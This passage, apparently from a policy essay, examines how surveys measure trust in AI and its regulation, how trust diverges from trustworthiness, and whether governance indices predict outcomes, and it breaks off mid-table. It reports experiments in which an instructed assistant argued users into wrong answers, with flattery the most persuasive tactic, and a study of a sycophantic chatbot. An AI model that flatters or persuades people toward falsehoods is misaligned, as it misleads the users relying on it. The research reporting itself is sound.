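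Survey results also depend on how researchers count people who choose the midpoint of a scale. Gillespie and colleagues' headline figure, that 54% of people are "wary" of trusting AI, combines the 35% who are unwilling with the 19% who chose the midpoint. More people are willing to trust AI than unwilling. When the same researchers report confidence in institutions, however, they often count the midpoint, "moderate confidence", as confidence. By that count, at least 65% of Norwegians have confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest. The OECD treats the midpoint of its scale as neutral, and found that over 40% of Norwegians were not confident about any of its six outcomes. The surveys asked different questions, but their treatment of the midpoint probably explains part of the contrast.

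"Don't know" answers cause similar trouble. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries who were asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. 19,389 said good, 14,414 said bad, and most of the rest hadn't heard of AI or didn't know. Before weighting, 57% of those with an opinion said AI is good for humanity, but only 47% of all respondents did, so a journalist could report either a majority or a minority. The choice matters far more in some countries. Flanders and Nungsari found that how "don't know" answers are treated could change the share of people counted as having a view by up to 32 percentage points.

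About a quarter of people were neutral or didn't know when the OECD asked them about government AI, which may be a more honest response than a firm opinion. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 83% of people knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, yet 43% agreed that the existing rules and safeguards were adequate and 38% disagreed. Since only 17% knew of a rule, at least about 26% of respondents (43 − 17) must have approved of the safeguards without knowing of any. In the Czech Republic only 5% knew of any AI rules, although the EU's AI Act had been in force since the previous August. Answers about adequacy therefore reflect people's general confidence more than the quality of the rules.

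Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they see. Bullock and colleagues' data allow a rough check for this, because respondents rated both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same statement with "oppose" in place of "support". On a scale from 1 to 7, someone who scores the first statement s should score the second 8 − s, so the two averages should add up to 8. They were 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30, so Americans agreed with each statement about 0.15 points too much on average. The researchers cancelled this out by reversing one of the two scores before averaging them.

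Gillespie and colleagues' measure of whether safeguards are adequate has no such protection, because all four of its statements are favourable. In India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, most people agreed that there is already too much regulation of AI. In at least three of these countries, most people also agreed that regulation is needed. Someone could sensibly believe both, for instance if the present rules are numerous but badly designed, but a habit of agreeing with survey statements would produce the same pattern. That habit would also raise these countries' scores for adequate safeguards.

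Fear of criticising the state is harder to detect. People in China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates report some of the highest confidence in their governments' use of AI, and some respondents there may not have felt free to say otherwise. But confidence is also high in Norway, where people have little reason to be afraid, so a high figure alone doesn't show whether respondents were afraid to criticise the state.

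Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people are hiding their views. They show one random group three harmless statements and another group the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government to regulate AI". Each person says only how many statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive one. If 80% had agreed when asked directly, roughly 20% of people probably hid their real view. The method needs large samples, because a small error in either average changes the estimate a lot.

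### Whether a trust scale works alike in two countries

Researchers don't agree on what "trust in AI" includes. For *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), Sun, Liu and colleagues developed a 22-statement scale that includes "The AI is reliable" and "AI is my close friend". The ten-statement scale in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) covers an AI system's capability, responsiveness to the user and transparency. Students and teachers whom Lai and colleagues interviewed at a Chinese high school also brought up privacy, copyright, accountability and the stakes of a task. Their scale leaves these out, so someone could get a high trust score while believing that nobody would be held responsible if the system caused harm.

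Even with identical statements, people in two countries may use the scale differently. Measurement invariance means that a scale works alike across groups, so that people with the same level of trust give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Researchers test for it by modelling each answer as

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is a person's answer and η is their actual trust, which nobody can observe directly. The loading λ is how strongly the answer depends on trust, the intercept τ is the part of the answer that doesn't depend on trust, and ε is random error.

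Suppose people in two countries have the same average trust, 3, and λ is 1 in both. If τ is 0.5 in the first country and 1.0 in the second, perhaps because people in the second agree more readily, the average answers will be 3.5 and 4.0. A ranking would put the second country ahead although its people trust AI no more than people in the first do.

The usual test has three main steps. Researchers check whether the statements form the same groups in each country, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether the intercepts are equal. If the loadings are equal, they can compare across countries how trust relates to other things, such as how often people use AI. To compare average levels of trust, they also need equal intercepts.

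Sun and colleagues ran this test on 700 people in China and 726 in the United States, recruited through online panels. The statements formed the same four groups in both countries (emotional trust, trust in competence, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk), and the loadings were equal. Only some of the intercepts were equal, so the researchers had to let the others differ between the countries. A simple average of the 22 answers would therefore mix real differences in trust with differences in how people respond to particular statements. The scale passed every step of the test when the researchers compared men with women.

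This is one scale in two countries, and it measures trust in AI systems, not in regulators. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) tests whether a scale of how trustworthy people consider scientists is comparable across 56 countries and regions. But such a test requires several statements about the same thing. Ipsos's ranking of trust in governments to regulate AI rests on a single question, so the test can't show whether 31% in the United States and 81% in Singapore are comparable. Different habits of answering probably don't explain all of that 50-point gap, but they could explain all of a smaller one, such as Germany's 49% against Spain's 55%.

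Gillespie and colleagues had one professional translator put the questionnaire into each language and another translate it back into English. This catches wrong words, but two correct translations of "trust" can still have slightly different meanings.

### Trusting people and trusting countries

The OECD found that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI. But countries with more trusting citizens aren't necessarily more optimistic about it.

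| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who trust the government | 80% | 30% |
| Optimists among those who trust it | 40% | 60% |
| Optimists among those who don't | 10% | 30% |
| Optimists overall | 34% | 39% |

In both countries, people who trust the government are 30 percentage points more likely to be optimistic about its AI than people who don't. A far larger share of people trust the government in Country A, but Country A is less optimistic overall because both those who trust the government and those who don't are more doubtful about its AI than the same groups in Country B. Perhaps Country A had a scandal over a faulty algorithm, or its newspapers report more on AI's failures. The national average doesn't show which explanation is right. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy, and drawing conclusions about groups from patterns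 among individuals can also go wrong.

Flanders and Nungsari found a similar pattern with science. People who are optimistic about science and technology in general are more likely to think AI is good for humanity, and this optimism was among the strongest predictors in all 24 countries. Yet the group of countries with the most favourable views of AI is religious and traditional and isn't especially optimistic about science, so something else must be raising its average view of AI.

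This is a problem for anyone who uses national averages to judge oversight, as the AGILE Index does when it scores public attitudes. People in one country could view AI more favourably than people in another because their country regulates it better, because they have had less bad news about it, or because they use survey scales differently.

Correlations among individuals are also weaker evidence about oversight than they seem. The OECD found that people who expect the government to regulate new technologies appropriately were confident in an average of 0.75 more of the six AI outcomes than otherwise similar people, a stronger link than for any other view of government in the survey. The OECD calls this an effect and suggests that better governance could start a virtuous cycle. But people who expect their country to cut greenhouse gas emissions were also confident in 0.39 more outcomes.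 Climate policy is unlikely to make government AI fairer, so a general good opinion of the government probably explains part of both results. Gillespie and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.67) between trusting AI and thinking its regulation adequate, but warn against inferring causation from it.

Comparing a country with itself over time avoids some of these difficulties, because the way people answer survey questions changes slowly. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale, and worry rose from 2.6 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. The average view of whether safeguards are adequate stayed at 4.0 out of 7. People became more worried about AI but, on average, no more critical of its regulation, a difference that a single question about "trust in AI" would not have shown.

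### What surveys do measure well

Opinion surveys are good evidence of what people expect, and people act on their expectations, right or wrong. The OECD found that public resistance was a potential challenge in almost half of the government AI projects it reviewed. Officials who want to know where people might resist a project have good reason to survey them.

Surveys can also record experience, as the household surveys of bribery did. Gillespie and colleagues found that four in five people were concerned about harms from AI, while two in five said they had experienced or observed some, such as a loss of privacy or inaccurate results. The second figure is more useful for judging oversight, but it would be better if it excluded harms that people had only observed, since many people can observe the same incident. Researchers could then ask respondents whether anyone told them that AI was involved,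 whether they complained, and whether a person looked at the case again. Respondents can answer these questions without knowing any AI law, and their answers would show whether a right to redress works in practice.

General surveys will still miss harms that fall on a small group. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against 26,000 families, according to the OECD. The Netherlands has roughly eight million households, so a typical sample of 1,000 people would have included about three from those families. To find such harm, researchers need to survey the people an AI system makes decisions about, such as everyone whose benefits a government has stopped.

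Surveys are the most direct evidence of public consent short of a vote. Experts can judge whether a system is safe, but they can't decide for other people whether its risks are acceptable. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 72% of people accepted the use of AI at least moderately, though only 33% did so highly or completely. Asked what would make them more willing to trust an AI system, 86% chose a right to keep their data out of it and 74% chose checks by an independent third party. People may not behave as they predict, but their answers show which protections they want. Most of them don't know which protections they already have, however, which makes their consent less meaningful.

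## Why trust and trustworthiness can diverge

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system or institution, or their belief that they can rely on it. Trustworthiness is whether the system or institution deserves that reliance for a given task. If a survey finds that more people trust AI regulators than last year, the regulators may have improved, or people may have changed their minds for some other reason.

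### Well-placed trust

In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust benefits the people who give it only if it is well placed. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff and lost their money, while some parents distrusted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and exposed their children to measles. Because people can trust too much or too little, O'Neill rejects the aim of increasing trust in her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* and proposes "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust" instead.

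O'Neill thinks polls are little help in judging trustworthiness, because they record attitudes towards whole types of people or institutions, and people can hold those attitudes without evidence. In practice, people have to judge particular claims and promises. Someone can distrust bank managers in general and sensibly rely on their own. Evidence of trustworthiness is harder to get, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy.

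The political scientist Russell Hardin argued that you trust someone when you believe they have an interest of their own in taking your interests seriously, often because they want the relationship to continue. An AI company that would lose customers after a harmful incident has this kind of reason to be trustworthy, but the reason is weaker if the company can keep the incident secret.

The term "calibrated trust" comes from John Lee and Katrina See's research on automation. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) explain in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that trust is calibrated when it matches what a system can and can't do. Overtrust is confidence that a system doesn't warrant, and undertrust is rejecting a system that is safe and reliable.

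| Trust | Trustworthiness | Result | Example | What a survey shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Well-placed trust | A patient acts on an accurate diagnosis | High trust |
| High | Low | Overtrust | A saver gives money to Madoff | High trust |
| Low | High | Undertrust | A parent refuses a safe vaccine | Low trust |
| Low | Low | Well-placed distrust | A customer ignores a chatbot that invents refund rules | Low trust |

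A survey can distinguish the top two rows from the bottom two, but not the saver from the patient or the parent from the customer.

Comparing average trust with average accuracy also can't show whether people trust each system the right amount. Suppose one AI system is right 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, and people expect each to be right 70% of the time. Both averages are 70%, but people trust the better system too little and the worse one too much.

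In 2021, Alon Jacovi and colleagues added the condition that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts an accurate system because they like its logo has the right amount of trust, but would trust it just as much if it became inaccurate. This suggests an experiment in which researchers change how good a system is and see whether people's trust changes too.

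Researchers use "trust" and "trustworthiness" loosely, which makes results hard to compare. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang et al., 2025) found that some researchers use "trustworthiness" for a property of the system and others for what people perceive. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens et al., 2026) also separates trust as an attitude from trusting behaviour, such as following a system's advice. It describes a preprint study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either.

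### What changes trust on its own

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested several features that change how an AI answer looks but not what it says. They showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI search on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point trust scale.

Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points, with no significant difference between valid references and broken or invented ones. By Jacovi and colleagues' standard, the extra trust was unwarranted. Li and Aral also told some participants what share of users had found an answer helpful, but the numbers were random. Low numbers reduced trust by about 0.2 points compared with high ones. Highlighting passages according to the model's confidence in them lowered trust by 0.16 points. A company that cared only about its trust score would therefore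 add links, whether or not they worked, and hide its model's uncertainty.

These effects are small. The increase from references is only 1.5% of the scale's range, and it came from seeing a few answers in an experiment. Repeated exposure might produce larger or smaller changes.

Fluent conversation has a much larger effect on behaviour. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an AI assistant recommended a wrong answer to a question that participants had already answered correctly. Only 17% switched to the wrong answer when the assistant just stated it, compared with 42% when it could argue for the answer in conversation. Across the conversations, flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion. Gulati (2026) similarly argues in *Earned, Not Manufactured* that humanlike cues can create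 trust in a chatbot whether or not it meets any standard of transparency or accountability.

Certificates and labels should in principle do better, because they can tell people about tests they couldn't run themselves, but the evidence on whether people respond to them is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advice called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. It also cites experiments in which labels had no effect on trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which trust labels for AI raised trust and another that found no evidence of this. One proposed explanation is that labels raise trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness. If so, they add the most trust where people should be most careful, unless the certifier refuses to label poor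 systems.

People also carry trust over from one institution to another. *What drives trust in regulatory agencies?* (Kappler, Verhoest and colleagues, 2024) reviews research suggesting that citizens who know little about EU institutions judge them by how much they trust national ones. A rival theory predicts that people disappointed by their own government trust the EU more. On either theory, a new AI regulator could start with high or low public trust before it had inspected anything.

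News coverage also affects trust. O'Neill observes that commentators look for striking cases of untrustworthy behaviour and treat trustworthy behaviour as too normal to report. They may then suggest that everyone in the same profession is equally bad. Public trust in a regulator can therefore depend heavily on how many failures come to light.

### Do people notice when an AI system is wrong?

Jones and colleagues ran the test that Jacovi and colleagues' definition suggests, by varying an assistant's accuracy. Psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half right. Each then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.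 In the fifth, it argued against the participant's own answer. The researchers gave only some participants the correct answer after each conversation.

The table gives the share of participants who adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Participants learned the correct answers | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
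| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

In the first two experiments, participants were unsure about the fifth question. In the third, it was the question they were most confidently right about, so the assistant always argued for a false answer. With both kinds of question, people who learned the correct answers relied much less on an assistant that had misled them, while people who didn't learn them showed no significant difference in how much they relied on the two assistants. Even with feedback, 61% of participants in the first experiment followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row.

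Participants also started with high trust and lost it when they saw errors. High trust in a survey about a new system may therefore mean only that its users haven't yet found out about its mistakes.

The setting was artificial, since the participants were students, the researchers had chosen difficult questions, and few real assistants have instructions to mislead. But the condition without feedback resembles much ordinary use. People usually ask an assistant about things they don't know, and nobody tells them the correct answer afterwards.

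Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied a more realistic task. They showed 418 British adults 15 predictions by an AI system that assesses photographs of skin lesions for melanoma, and paid a bonus to those who best estimated its accuracy. Participants received different introductions to the system. One group learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Only this disclosure reliably affected how closely people's ratings matched the system's performance. The effect was modest and appeared in ratings of single predictions but not in a general questionnaire about trust. Showing people examples of confident or unconfident predictions made little difference.

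Participants' calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases, probably because they never learned which predictions were right. Ventura and colleagues found that the set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, far more than the introduction did, and they suggest that people noticed differences in quality. But part of this effect comes from measuring calibration as the distance between trust and actual performance. Performance differed between the sets, so calibration would have differed even if everyone had given identical ratings. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the raw trust ratings.

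Participants also barely distinguished between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy when they rated all three. The ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93. A survey therefore won't get independent evidence of trustworthiness by asking about it separately from trust, since both answers reflect the same impression.

Some errors are particularly hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measured how often people missed a mistake in an AI model's explanation and still reported high trust or agreement. This happened in 9% to 14% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself or included something invented, and in 35% to 42% when it left something out. In companies' safety reports, too, a missing test is probably harder to notice than a false statement about one.

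### When a warning changes opinions but not behaviour

People's opinions of a system can also differ from how they use it. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, participants without feedback rated the misleading assistant as wrong more often than the accurate one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar split in an experiment where 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, and others saw a warning about flattery or its effects. The notice changed nothing. The warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morality by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. But the warnings didn't reduce the chatbot's influence,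 and people felt just as understood and cared for.

A regulator that tested such a warning by asking people whether they trusted the chatbot would conclude that the warning worked. To find out whether it protects anyone, the regulator would have to observe whether people still follow the chatbot's bad advice.

### How better oversight can lower trust

Suppose a country has 100 harmful AI incidents a year and 10% of them become public. It then passes a reform that makes companies safer and requires more disclosure. Incidents fall to 60, and half of them become public.

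| | Harmful incidents | Share made public | Incidents the public hears about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| After the reform | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| A year later | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| No reform, more secrecy | 120 | 5% | 6 |

Harm has fallen by 40%, but the public hears of three times as many incidents. If people judge oversight by the news, trust will probably fall as oversight becomes more trustworthy. Trust could rise in the last row, where harm has increased and companies hide more of it.

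The number of visible incidents is the total multiplied by the share made public. With 60 incidents, the visible count exceeds the earlier 10 once that share passes about 17%, so even a modest increase in disclosure can outweigh a large drop in incidents. The effect is temporary, because once the share settles at half, visible incidents fall along with the total, as in the third row. Trust figures are therefore most misleading just after a disclosure rule takes effect, which is also when people most want to know whether the reform worked.

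People could interpret the number of public incidents correctly if they knew what share of all incidents become public. An inspector could estimate that share by taking a random sample of incidents from companies' internal records and checking how many had become public. If half had, the 30 public incidents would imply a total of about 60.

The example bears on a puzzle that O'Neill raises. Over twenty or thirty years, institutions introduced ever more audits, targets and reports, while polls mostly showed trust declining. O'Neill infers that something has gone wrong with accountability, since measures meant to restore trust seem to have reduced it further. But some of the decline may have come from people learning about failures that institutions used to hide. O'Neill's own argument that polls can't show that an institution is trustworthy also limits the inference, because a decline in polled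 trust then can't show that accountability has failed.

O'Neill is more persuasive about how institutions disclose information. Hospitals have patients sign consent forms so complicated that few can understand them. The doctors may be trustworthy, but the forms give patients no usable evidence of it. An AI company that publishes a 200-page safety report could have the same problem. O'Neill wants systems of accountability to give institutions a reason to behave well and to give non-experts evidence they can judge. An incident report written for a regulator may give a company good reason to behave well but still be hard for non-experts to judge.

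### Should governments try to raise trust?

Many policymakers regard trust as a goal in itself. When the European Commission announced its AI rules, its digital chief, Margrethe Vestager, said that trust in AI "is a must, not a nice-to-have". Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things* (2022) agrees and adds that regulators, as well as the technology, must earn the public's trust.

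A good practical argument for this view is that regulators depend on information that others volunteer and on companies that comply without constant inspection, as Kappler and colleagues point out. People are more willing to share information and comply when they trust the regulator and consider it legitimate. Very low trust can lead to evasion and dishonesty. An engineer who expects a regulator to leak names won't report a dangerous test result, even if the reporting law is good. More inspection can't replace trust completely, because someone still has to trust the inspectors. O'Neill writes in a lecture text from the University of Cambridge that trust is needed "precisely because all guarantees are incomplete".

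Busuioc and Maggetti, in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, object to what they call "manufactured trust". They say much research on public attitudes focuses on ways to make citizens trust AI, without examining whether the systems deserve it. This is especially worrying when governments use AI for decisions about people's lives, since such systems have often failed. Busuioc and Maggetti accept that unconditional distrust can also damage public services, but think some "healthy skepticism" is needed to keep AI fair and accountable.

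Li and Aral's results support this concern, since participants who trusted AI search more spent less time evaluating its answers. Users who check a system's output provide evidence of its errors, and a campaign that persuades them to stop checking would remove some of that evidence. Too much trust in regulators is also risky. CORDIS's *Why healthy distrust is an essential component of democracy*, a summary of an EU research project, warns that blind trust could contribute to regulatory capture, in which an agency stops putting the public interest first.

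Maggetti's own research suggests that scepticism has a drawback, though. *How trust matters for the performance and legitimacy of regulatory regimes* (Verhoest, Maggetti and colleagues, 2025) analysed surveys of people involved in regulation in several countries. Where they had a "trust but verify" attitude towards one another, they rated regulation as performing better. They considered the system more legitimate where they combined high trust with low distrust, and less legitimate where they were very watchful. These are correlations between perceptions, so they can't show that watchfulness improves regulation or harms its legitimacy. But they suggest that a government may not be able to maximise both watchfulness and legitimacy.

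The two sides disagree less about whether trust is useful than about whether governments should pursue it directly. I think Busuioc and Maggetti have the better case on that question, because the easiest ways to raise trust leave trustworthiness unchanged or reduce it. A minister with a target of 60% public trust could reach it sooner by disclosing fewer incidents than by preventing them. The argument for trust is an argument for particular kinds of cooperation, such as reporting incidents, making complaints and using systems that work, which a regulator can measure separately. Persuading people to use an AI system they have refused is a reasonable aim, but only after independent tests have shown that the system is safe.

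The EU AI Act is less clear about its aim than Vestager's slogan. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the Act wrongly treats AI as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. People can accept a risk because they have no alternative, for instance when a benefits office uses AI for every claim. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) notes that the Act promotes "trustworthy" AI but sets no explicit goal for human trust. That omission may be wise, since a law can more easily require tests and records than well-judged trust. *Regulating for Trust* argues that rules on which tasks AI may perform are more likely to influence trust than measures that make people aware of their own complacency, which is consistent with the weak results of warning labels.

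### Who is in a position to judge?

People who work with regulators know more about them than the public does, and some evidence suggests that their trust responds to performance. Kappler and colleagues asked 752 officials, politicians, company representatives and others involved in regulation in six European countries to read about a fictional energy regulator. An independent committee had criticised its staffing, procurement and decisions. In some versions the regulator had improved a few years later, and in others it hadn't. Trust averaged 6.32 on an eleven-point scale when the regulator had improved and 5.18 when it hadn't, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Whether the regulator was national or European made no significant difference.

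This shows that insiders use evidence about performance when they have it, but Kappler and colleagues had no comparison group from the general public, so we can't tell whether insiders use it better than other people. The task was also easy because an independent committee had already done the evaluation. The students in Jones and colleagues' study also adjusted their reliance when someone told them the correct answers, so reliable feedback may matter more than professional status.

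Knowledge of the subject helps as well. Jones and colleagues looked at participants' first conversations, when the assistant had no record to judge. These conversations were about questions participants had answered confidently. When the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded 84% if it was arguing for the truth and 57% if it was arguing for a falsehood. So people who were confidently right were harder to persuade than people who were confidently wrong. When participants were unsure of their answers, the assistant was about as persuasive with falsehoods as with the truth.

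In Li and Aral's experiment, references swayed people who used AI often just as much as people who rarely did, although they had a larger effect on people with less education and on those who worked outside technology. People learn little about a system's accuracy from using it every day if they never find out when it was wrong.

Informed groups' trust should track trustworthiness better than the public's when those groups learn how decisions turned out and see a fair sample of them. A hospital doctor who later gets the biopsy results can find out how often an AI system misjudges skin lesions. A bank employee who uses AI to reject loan applications can't learn as much, because nobody discovers whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Staff at an AI company may see many more failures than outsiders do.

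People affected by an AI system often know things its operators don't, such as whether a decision relied on the wrong income or address, but they see only part of how the system performs. Someone who wins an appeal against a stopped benefit learns that the decision was wrong, while someone who never appeals may not find out. A survey of successful appellants would make the system look worse than it is, and a survey of all claimants would include many who can't tell whether their decision was right. A researcher could have an independent reviewer recheck a random sample of decisions, tell those claimants the result, and then ask how much they trust the system.

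## Testing scores against outcomes and direct evidence

An independent reviewer can recheck a benefits decision within weeks, but a country's preparedness score usually takes much longer to check because the disaster it concerns may not come for decades. The Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries' readiness for epidemics and other biological threats, got a quick test because it came out in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world.

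### A pandemic tests a preparedness index

The index's makers used much the same method as the makers of the AI indices. According to *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, they used public sources to answer 140 questions about each country, then grouped the answers into 34 indicators and six categories, such as early detection and rapid response. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. New Zealand had 54.0, and Fiji, in 168th place, had 25.7. In late February 2020, President Donald Trump cited the ranking to argue that the United States was well prepared.

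By June the two top-ranked countries were among the worst hit, while Fiji had virtually eliminated the virus. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* compares countries' ranks on the index with their ranks for reported deaths per million people. The two ranks were within 20 places of each other for only 20 of 178 countries. If the rankings were unrelated, we would expect about 39, so by this measure the index did worse than chance.

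Another early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.31 between the index and deaths per million. This is weak and in the wrong direction, since countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths. The correlation was similar, at 0.37, for a second assessment of health security, the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, so they had good convergent validity but, on this evidence, no predictive validity. The fairly good agreement among three AI indices about governance could be just as uninformative.

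Later studies found different results. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the United Kingdom over time. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between their scores and death rates was 0.52, so higher-scoring countries again tended to have higher death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, the direction the index's makers would have expected. Part of the early result may reflect where the virus arrived first, since rich countries with busy airports tended to score well and to import cases early.

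Official death counts include only the deaths that doctors and laboratories identify as COVID-19, and some countries identify a far larger share than others. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for this, and then for the age of each population, while holding national income constant. The table shows the difference in death rates associated with each additional 10% on the index, 300 days after a country's first case.

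| Death rate used | Difference for each 10% on the index | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | +3% | −7% to +14% |
| Corrected for missing data | −7% | −17% to +4% |
| Corrected for missing data and age | −10% | −19% to 0% |

Most of the change comes from the missing data and only a little from age. This is consistent with *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026), a more recent analysis of selected countries in which adjusting for age barely changed the ranking. Well-prepared countries had looked bad in the first studies partly because they were better at finding and recording deaths, an ability that also raised their index scores.

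Excess mortality avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's diagnosis. It is the number of deaths from all causes above what a country would expect in normal times. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* also uses it to calculate "unexplained" deaths, which are excess deaths not attributed to COVID-19. Suppose a country expects 1,000 deaths, records 1,200 and attributes 80 of them to COVID-19. Its excess is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20%, and its unexplained deaths are (200 − 80) ÷ 1,000, or 12%. Some of the unexplained deaths will be undiagnosed cases, and others may be people who couldn't get treatment for something else. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* reports that the United States did badly on estimates of excess deaths but was far from the worst. Russia, Mexico and India all had higher rates.

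Even with the better measure, the index isn't clearly useful. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association was weak from 2022 to 2024. When advanced and emerging economies were considered separately, it was not statistically significant in most years for either group. Madden found a rank correlation of −0.69 between age-adjusted excess mortality and income per head. So the claim that higher scores went with worse outcomes resulted mostly from the outcome and date that researchers chose, but income per head alone might have predicted countries' death rates about as well as the index did.

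*Should policy makers trust composite indices?* considers the explanation that the index measured capacity and some leaders failed to use the capacity they had. It rejects this as a complete explanation because the index was supposed to capture everything relevant that was publicly known at the time. The explanation is reasonable for an index that claims only to find gaps in a country's defences, but it doesn't help anyone who uses the ranking as a forecast. AI scorecards have the same weakness, since a company can have a detailed safety framework and ignore it, as xAI did with Grok 4.

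### A similar test for AI scores

It is an open question whether AI governance scores predict anything comparable. Levy Yeyati compared AI indices with one another and with national income, but not with incidents, enforcement or what companies do. GIRAI's latest evidence dates from September 2025, so there has been little time for effects to appear.

In a convincing study, researchers would compare the unchanged scores from a published edition of an index with a later outcome. Before seeing any results, they would announce which outcome they would use, on what date and for which countries. This matters because, in the COVID-19 studies, a researcher free to choose among dates and death counts could have reported a positive correlation, a negative one or none.

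The outcome should also be one that good oversight doesn't make more visible. For countries, it could be the share of randomly chosen high-risk AI systems that an inspector finds to have the human oversight the law requires. For companies, it could be the number of serious failures per thousand test runs, taken from internal records by an independent reviewer. The researchers would then test whether the score predicts this outcome better than national income does for countries, or size does for companies.

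Company scorecards would be very hard to test this way because they cover so few companies. The latest AI Safety Index covers nine, so a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. For GIRAI's 135 countries the threshold is only 0.17, but that assumes the countries are independent of one another, and 21 of them share the EU's AI Act.

Researchers could also test a law without an index. For example, they could compare developers just above SB 53's computing-power threshold with those just below it, before and after the law took effect. Few developers are near the threshold, so the result would be suggestive at best.

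### Trouble with incident data

The number of AI incidents is a poor outcome measure for any of these studies, though it is the obvious one. Public databases depend heavily on what journalists notice, and official ones on what the law requires companies to report. A country with a free press and a strict reporting rule will therefore seem more dangerous than one with neither, just as countries that counted COVID-19 deaths carefully seemed worse prepared.

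Researchers can correct for this to some extent if they have two separate lists of incidents. Suppose journalists find 40 incidents in a country, the regulator receives reports of 30, and 12 are on both lists. The regulator has heard of 12 of the journalists' 40, or 30%. If it has also heard of 30% of all incidents, the total is

30 ÷ 0.3 = 100

Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The method is accurate only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Dramatic incidents probably reach both journalists and regulators, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If 20 incidents were on both lists, the estimate would be only 60.

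Incidents are also hard to assign to countries. A company in one country may train a model, a company in a second may build it into a product, and the product may harm someone in a third. A database could list the incident under any of the three countries. Comparisons between countries will also underestimate what the AI Act achieved if it leads a developer to make a model safer for all its users, because people in countries without such a law benefit too.

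A simple correlation could also make strict rules look harmful when they aren't. Countries with many AI companies have more opportunities for incidents and more reason to legislate, and incidents prompt further rules. The July 2026 intrusion, for example, led California's government to propose more testing and reporting.

### How little a quiet decade proves

The harms that most worry frontier developers and regulators are catastrophes that have never happened. A short calculation known as the rule of three shows that their absence is weak evidence that oversight works.

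If a catastrophe has a probability p each year, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a lucky run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to −ln(0.05) ÷ n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the bound is about 3 ÷ n.

| Years without a catastrophe | Rule of three | Exact upper bound on yearly risk |
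|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
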